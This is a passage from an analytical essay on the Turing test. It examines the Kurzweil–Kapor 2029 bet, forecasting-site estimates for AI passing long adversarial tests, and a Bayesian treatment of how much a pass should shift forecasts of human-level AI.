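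In 2014, people congratulated Kurzweil on winning the bet after the announcement that Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil replied that this was premature, because the chatbot's persona in effect restricted the conversation and five minutes was short enough to fool naive judges. When he talked to the chatbot himself, it repeated itself word for word, couldn't say how many marbles were in a bowl, and kept asking where he lived after he had told it. When the Long Now Foundation asked whether the event was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil's refusal to claim a win makes him more credible as a judge of later claims.

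Language models have revived the same objections. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus argued that fooling many people some of the time doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. Kurzweil had Minsky say almost exactly that. But Marcus wouldn't accept a harder test either, because he thinks the Turing test measures human gullibility. Kurzweil thinks the right rules solve that problem. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he doubted that fifteen minutes, which he took to be Turing's figure, was enough, so Jones and Bergen's longer games would presumably not satisfy him.

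No official trial appears to have been publicly reported by late 2026. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on which forecasters favour Kurzweil to win, isn't due to resolve until January 2030. The bet's rules provide for a final session in 2029, and any committee member, including Kurzweil, who wants an earlier one has to find the money for it.

### Two hours is still short

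Even the bet's two-hour interviews test only whether a computer can pass for a short time. If a judge and a candidate take turns typing at 40 words a minute, they produce about 4,800 words in two hours. Current models can read all of that at once, so the computer doesn't need lasting memory or the ability to learn over months. But if the committee lets the three judges compare notes before voting, the computer has to tell them all the same life story.

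The choice of judges partly makes up for the short interviews. The rules don't require experts, but Kapor or his representative sits on the committee and has an incentive to push for judges who know how language models fail. Choosing such judges could matter more than extra time, as the choice of interrogators seemed to in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

Repeating the trial also helps expose weaknesses. Three trials include nine interviews with the computer, conducted by nine different people if the committee appoints new judges each time. A weakness that comes up in one interview in five would have an 87% chance of appearing at least once.

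Even so, the computer might not lose the bet, because it can pass a trial when one of the three judges identifies it. Judges could identify a computer in three of its nine interviews, one in each trial, and it would still pass all three trials. If those judges weren't just guessing, and the risk of being identified stayed at one in three for every two hours, the same computer would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 24 hours of questioning undetected.

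## Forecasts that use the test, and how much a pass should change them

In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions into a single estimate, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet. Other forecasters have included a Turing test in their definition of AGI, such as the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) and the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

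Where this table estimates a date, it gives the median, which forecasters thought the event was as likely to come before as after.

| Event | Turing test required | Other requirements | Estimate | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil wins the bet (Metaculus) | Two-hour interviews with three judges | None | 85% | November 2025 |
| Long, informed, adversarial pass (Metaculus) | At least two hours, with AI experts as judges and as human witnesses | None | May 2029 | October 2025 |
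| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Loebner Prize silver medal standard | Include a school maths exam and an Atari game | September 2027 | July to October 2026 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Two hours, adversarial, with text, images and audio | Include robotics, expert knowledge and programming | April 2030 | November 2026 |
| AGI follows a silver-standard pass (Metaculus) | Loebner Prize silver medal standard | An AGI system | 1.3 years later | November 2025 |
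| AGI (Samotsvety) | Adversarial, against a top-5% human who can consult experts | None | 31% by 2030 | January 2023 |
| Advanced AI (the tournament) | Two hours, adversarial | Expert knowledge, programming and an Atari game | 2046 or 2060, depending on the group | October 2022 |

### What the estimates depend on

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the Metaculus estimate of Kurzweil's chance of winning the bet rose from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in October 2024, and calls this perhaps the best example of a forecast that supports short AI timelines. To turn that 80% into a chance of AGI, we also need to know how likely it is that a machine good enough to win the bet would be AGI, and the people forecasting the bet weren't estimating that.

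They may also be too confident about the bet itself. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, two markets on the same bet stood at 52% and 55% in November 2025, according to *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The gap of 30 percentage points between them and Manifold's traders is large for a question with written rules.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) has the strictest requirements for judges. The judges and the human witnesses must all be experts on how current AI systems fail, and they must all try to make the machine lose. The pass mark is more lenient, as at least half the judges have to rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, a machine would pass if half the judges each rated at least one witness as less human than the machine, even if the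 other half ranked the machine last. If judges couldn't tell the machine from the humans, only about one in six would rank it last.

Forecasters gave this test only just over a 50% chance of being passed by the end of 2029, compared with 85% for the bet. Expert judges probably explain part of the difference. The bet also has a final session in 2029, while nobody has promised to hold the other test. The forecasting question resolves only when someone publishes a credible account of a pass, so forecasters are predicting when that account will be published, which could be years after a machine first has the ability.

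The silver medal standard is one of four requirements in the forecasting question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent who can look for a weak point and keep pressing on it. According to the essay, the 2018 finals had four rounds, in which each of four judges questioned every program alongside a human for 25 minutes, and a program needed to fool half the judges. Even a perfect imitator would miss the medal 31% of the time if each judge could only guess at random.

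The most demanding list belongs to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). One system has to pass the two-hour test, show that it could direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions and solve programming problems. Its median date has moved a long way and come back:

- 4 April 2030 in February 2025, on Metaculus
- October 2033 in October 2025
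- September 2032 in March 2026, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*
- February 2033 in June 2026, on Metaculus
- 8 November 2030 between July and October 2026, on Metaculus
- 15 April 2030 in November 2026, on Metaculus

After 21 months of rapid progress, the median forecast was eleven days later than at the start. It had moved by more than three years in each direction in that time, so it is a poor reason to plan around a particular year. The forecasters were also unsure. When the median was November 2030, they gave a 25% chance to a date before March 2028 and a 25% chance to one after October 2036.

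Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) estimates that AGI will follow a silver-standard pass by 1.3 years. This estimate deserves less weight than the others because only 41 people contributed to it. About 1,800 people forecast the date of weakly general AI and 1,900 forecast the date of general AI. When the site listed those two forecasts together in 2026, their medians were three years and two months apart. That gap doesn't strictly contradict the 1.3-year estimate, since the questions have different requirements, but 1.3 years looks short.

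The tournament's forecasts are the oldest. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts took part, though only some answered the question about advanced AI. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI by 2040, although their requirements were stricter.

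The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. That's a good reason to discount the 2060 forecast heavily and the 2046 forecast somewhat less.

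### Why the short passes settled none of these questions

Jones and Bergen's games used only text and lasted at most fifteen minutes, and most of the interrogators were not AI experts. A silver medal round lasted twenty-five minutes, and the other tests with a fixed length require two hours. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* states that only a test that the Long Now Foundation arranges will count, so even a two-hour pass at a university wouldn't decide the bet.

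Forecasters seem to have treated the five-minute result as minor news. In February 2025, a month before Jones and Bergen reported it, the median Metaculus forecast for a long, informed, adversarial pass was 7 February 2029. By October it was 10 May 2029. Other news could have hidden a small effect, but forecasters didn't conclude that a two-hour pass would soon follow.

Traders in Manifold's *AGI When?* argued about the same result. One thought it was strong evidence that AI could pass the full test, or soon would. Another, who had taken part in the experiment online, thought the other participants were poor judges and said it was certainly not a high-quality test. The second trader has the better argument, because so many of the interrogators made small talk.

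Vague criteria can also leave a question unresolved, even after a good test. The Loebner Prize is no longer held and its last contest had no judges, so anyone applying its silver medal standard has to decide what the contest would have required. Metaculus' administrators interpret the standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. They resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as "Ambiguous". Another question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, attracted 791 forecasters, who put the probability at 60%. As of December 2024, it had closed but had not been resolved.

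The general AI question is carefully worded but still leaves room for dispute. The system must "reliably" pass the two-hour test, but one demonstration is enough if the administrators think the test was well designed, even though one success can't establish reliability.

The shortage of trials may be the biggest obstacle. When a trader on Manifold asked when the tests would take place, others could point only to the one that ends Kurzweil's bet. One of them suggested that Kurzweil or Kapor might concede before then, which would settle the bet without a test result. A machine could therefore become able to pass years before anyone found out.

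This may be partly why forecast dates keep moving later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI. By June 2026, the median had moved to June 2028. Forecasters may have expected too much of the machines or of the people who would have to organise a test, and we can't tell which while the question is unresolved.

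It also can't show who forecasts well. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. They add that different definitions of AGI explain only some of the disagreement about dates, since people with the same information and definition still reach very different conclusions.

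### How far a pass should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much to learn from a pass. Let A mean that a system has broad human-level ability, here the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Then

P(A | pass) = P(A) × P(pass | A) / [P(A) × P(pass | A) + P(not A) × P(pass | not A)]

The result depends on how much more often capable systems pass than other systems do. Passing often isn't enough.

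Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system has broad human-level ability, and it then passes a five-minute test. Out of 100 such systems, 20 would have the ability. If 90% of those 20 pass and 80% of the other 80 do, then 18 capable systems and 64 others pass. About 22% of the systems that pass are therefore capable, so the pass should raise your estimate by only about two percentage points.

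The next table does the same for longer tests. All the pass rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Test | Capable systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance of broad ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Two hours, adversarial | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| One year | 60% | 3% | 83% | 9% |

A longer test makes a pass more informative even though capable systems pass it less often. A year-long test gives them more chances to show too much knowledge or slip out of character, so only 60% pass. But far fewer of the other systems pass, and this has a larger effect on how informative a pass is.

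Failing a five-minute test roughly halves the estimate, from 20% to 11%, while passing one raises it by only two points, as we should expect from an easy test. Failing a year-long test lowers the estimate slightly less than failing a two-hour one, because two in five capable systems would fail the year-long test too.

The figure of 83% depends mostly on the assumption that only 3% of less capable systems could pass for a year. If 10% could, the estimate would be 60%. No one has reported even an hour-long blind test of a modern language model, so people could reasonably argue for either figure. Researchers could narrow the range with a much smaller experiment, by taking several systems that clearly fail at ordinary professional work and measuring how long each could pass.

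How much a pass should change a forecast also depends on how developers prepared the machine. *The flawed Turing test* appeals to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Suppose a prize for passing led developers to train systems specifically for the two-hour test, and this increased the share of less capable systems that pass from 30% to 60%. A pass would then raise the estimate from 20% to 25% instead of 40%.

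Repeating a test of the same length adds little evidence after the first pass. Ten five-minute passes would raise the estimate from 20% to 45% if they were independent, but a system that can get through five minutes of small talk without broad ability can usually do so again. Ten passes mainly show that the first wasn't a fluke. Evidence from tests of different lengths also overlaps. A system that lasts a year has also lasted two hours, so the 83% already includes whatever the first two hours showed.

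### When a capable system says it is an AI

If developers train a system to admit that it is a machine, it could fail in its first minute however capable it is.

If developers train half of the capable systems, and none of the others, to refuse to pose as human, the share of capable systems that pass the two-hour test falls from 80% to 40%. A failure then lowers the estimate from 20% to 18%, rather than to 7%. A pass raises it to 25%, rather than to 40%, because capable systems make up a smaller share of those that pass. If nine in ten capable systems refused, a failure would raise the estimate to 25%.

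If developers trained half of all systems to be honest, whatever their ability, a pass would still raise the estimate to 40%, because capable and less capable systems would lose the same proportion of their passes. A failure would lower it to 15%. How much a result should change the estimate therefore depends on which developers train their systems to be honest, as well as how many do.

A company that wants customers to trust its model has little reason to have its best one spend a year lying about being human. One Manifold trader went further and thought that no one would ever train an AI to lie well enough to pass, in which case Kapor would win the bet. That is too strong, because the models in Jones and Bergen's experiments posed as human when prompted to, and a developer who wanted to win could train a special version.

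Organisers could avoid most of this problem by publishing why each machine failed.

### From a single system to a date

The calculation so far is about what a system can do now, but most forecasts are about when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose the system is the most capable in existence. You think there is a 20% chance that it already has broad human-level ability, and a 50% chance that some system will have it by the end of 2030. If this system doesn't have it, the chance that one will by the end of 2030 is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.

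A five-minute pass would raise the 50% to 51%. A two-hour pass would raise it to 62.5% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.375), and a year-long pass to about 90%. These figures are slightly too low if a pass also suggests that a system without the ability is close to getting it. They are too high if the forecaster has already accounted for the abilities that let the machine pass. For example, someone who has used a model daily for a year and watched it remember everything learns less from a judge who reports the same thing.

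### Would a sustained pass come before human-level AI?

A pass can give early warning of human-level AI only if it comes first. Forecasters disagree about whether a machine would pass a demanding Turing test before, at about the same time as, or after reaching human-level AI. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing when a machine becomes able to pass for a year with when someone documents that one has.

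Human-level AI could come well before a pass because imitation requires extra abilities that are useless for most work. Samotsvety admit this weakness in their definition, since judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. Johnson reports that four scholars at UC San Diego, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, concluded that current language models are AGI "by reasonable standards". If they are right, AGI arrived before anyone had tested a machine for an hour. Most of the definitions in this section are stricter than theirs.

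The two might instead arrive together, if a machine needs the same things for both, such as lasting memory and the ability to learn from its mistakes. A trader in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* thought anything less than true AGI was unlikely to pass a long, informed, adversarial test. Another participant thought the criteria had nothing to do with AGI.

A reader of *On the Loebner Silver Prize* gives a different reason to expect them close together. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, it could soon build a system able to win the silver medal, along with much else. The essay's author replies that automating research may be harder than winning the medal, because a fake human doesn't need to be a brilliant researcher.

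That reply is also the main argument for a pass coming first, since a machine playing an ordinary person needs no professional skill. Companies that sell companion chatbots have a commercial reason to give them a stable personality and a memory that lasts for years, whether or not the same systems can do engineering work such as designing a bridge. A reader commenting on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* adds that an AI could pass and still have little economic effect, perhaps because of regulation or because it cost more than the workers it might replace.

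The tournament provides some evidence that forecasters expected this order. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI, defined as including a two-hour pass, was 2060. In a later survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and full substitute for human labour, or would change the world as much. If both answers reflect the same beliefs, they gave at most about a one in four chance (0.13/0.5) of AI on that scale by 2070, even if a system met the test-based definition by then. But more people answered the survey than the original question, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy.

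More recent forecasts show a similar gap. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a panel of experts and superforecasters gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The Metaculus median for general AI that month was 2033, even though its definition includes robotics. The forecasters were different people, so the definitions can't account for the whole 17-year gap. But every task on the Metaculus list is fairly short, and a system could complete them all without being able to hold down a job.

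How much warning a pass gives depends on the length of the test as well as the order. Metaculus forecasters gave a gap of 16 months between a silver-standard pass and human-level AI. If a machine became able to pass that far ahead, a two-hour test could give more than a year's notice, but a year-long test would leave four months. If the organisers also took six months to recruit judges, they would report the result two months after human-level AI arrived. The most convincing test therefore gives the least warning, and fast progress makes this worse. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, the figure Faisal gives, the best models at the end of a year-long test could handle tasks about ten times as long as the best models could at the start.

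Organisers could help by reporting every month how many judges had identified the machine and how many had wrongly accused a human. Six months of passing results would be weaker evidence than twelve, but people could still act on it. Organisers could also start testing a newer model every few months, so that the results didn't all concern a system its makers had already replaced.

If human-level AI comes before a pass, the pass gives no warning of it, although it might convince people who doubted the other evidence. That order seems the most likely for a documented year-long pass. No one appears to be running such a test, honest systems would fail it, and a developer whose machine could do most human work would have more valuable uses for it than exchanging letters for a year. The ability to pass could still arrive earlier and go unnoticed, so anyone who wants the warning will have to organise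 the test before they think a machine can pass it.
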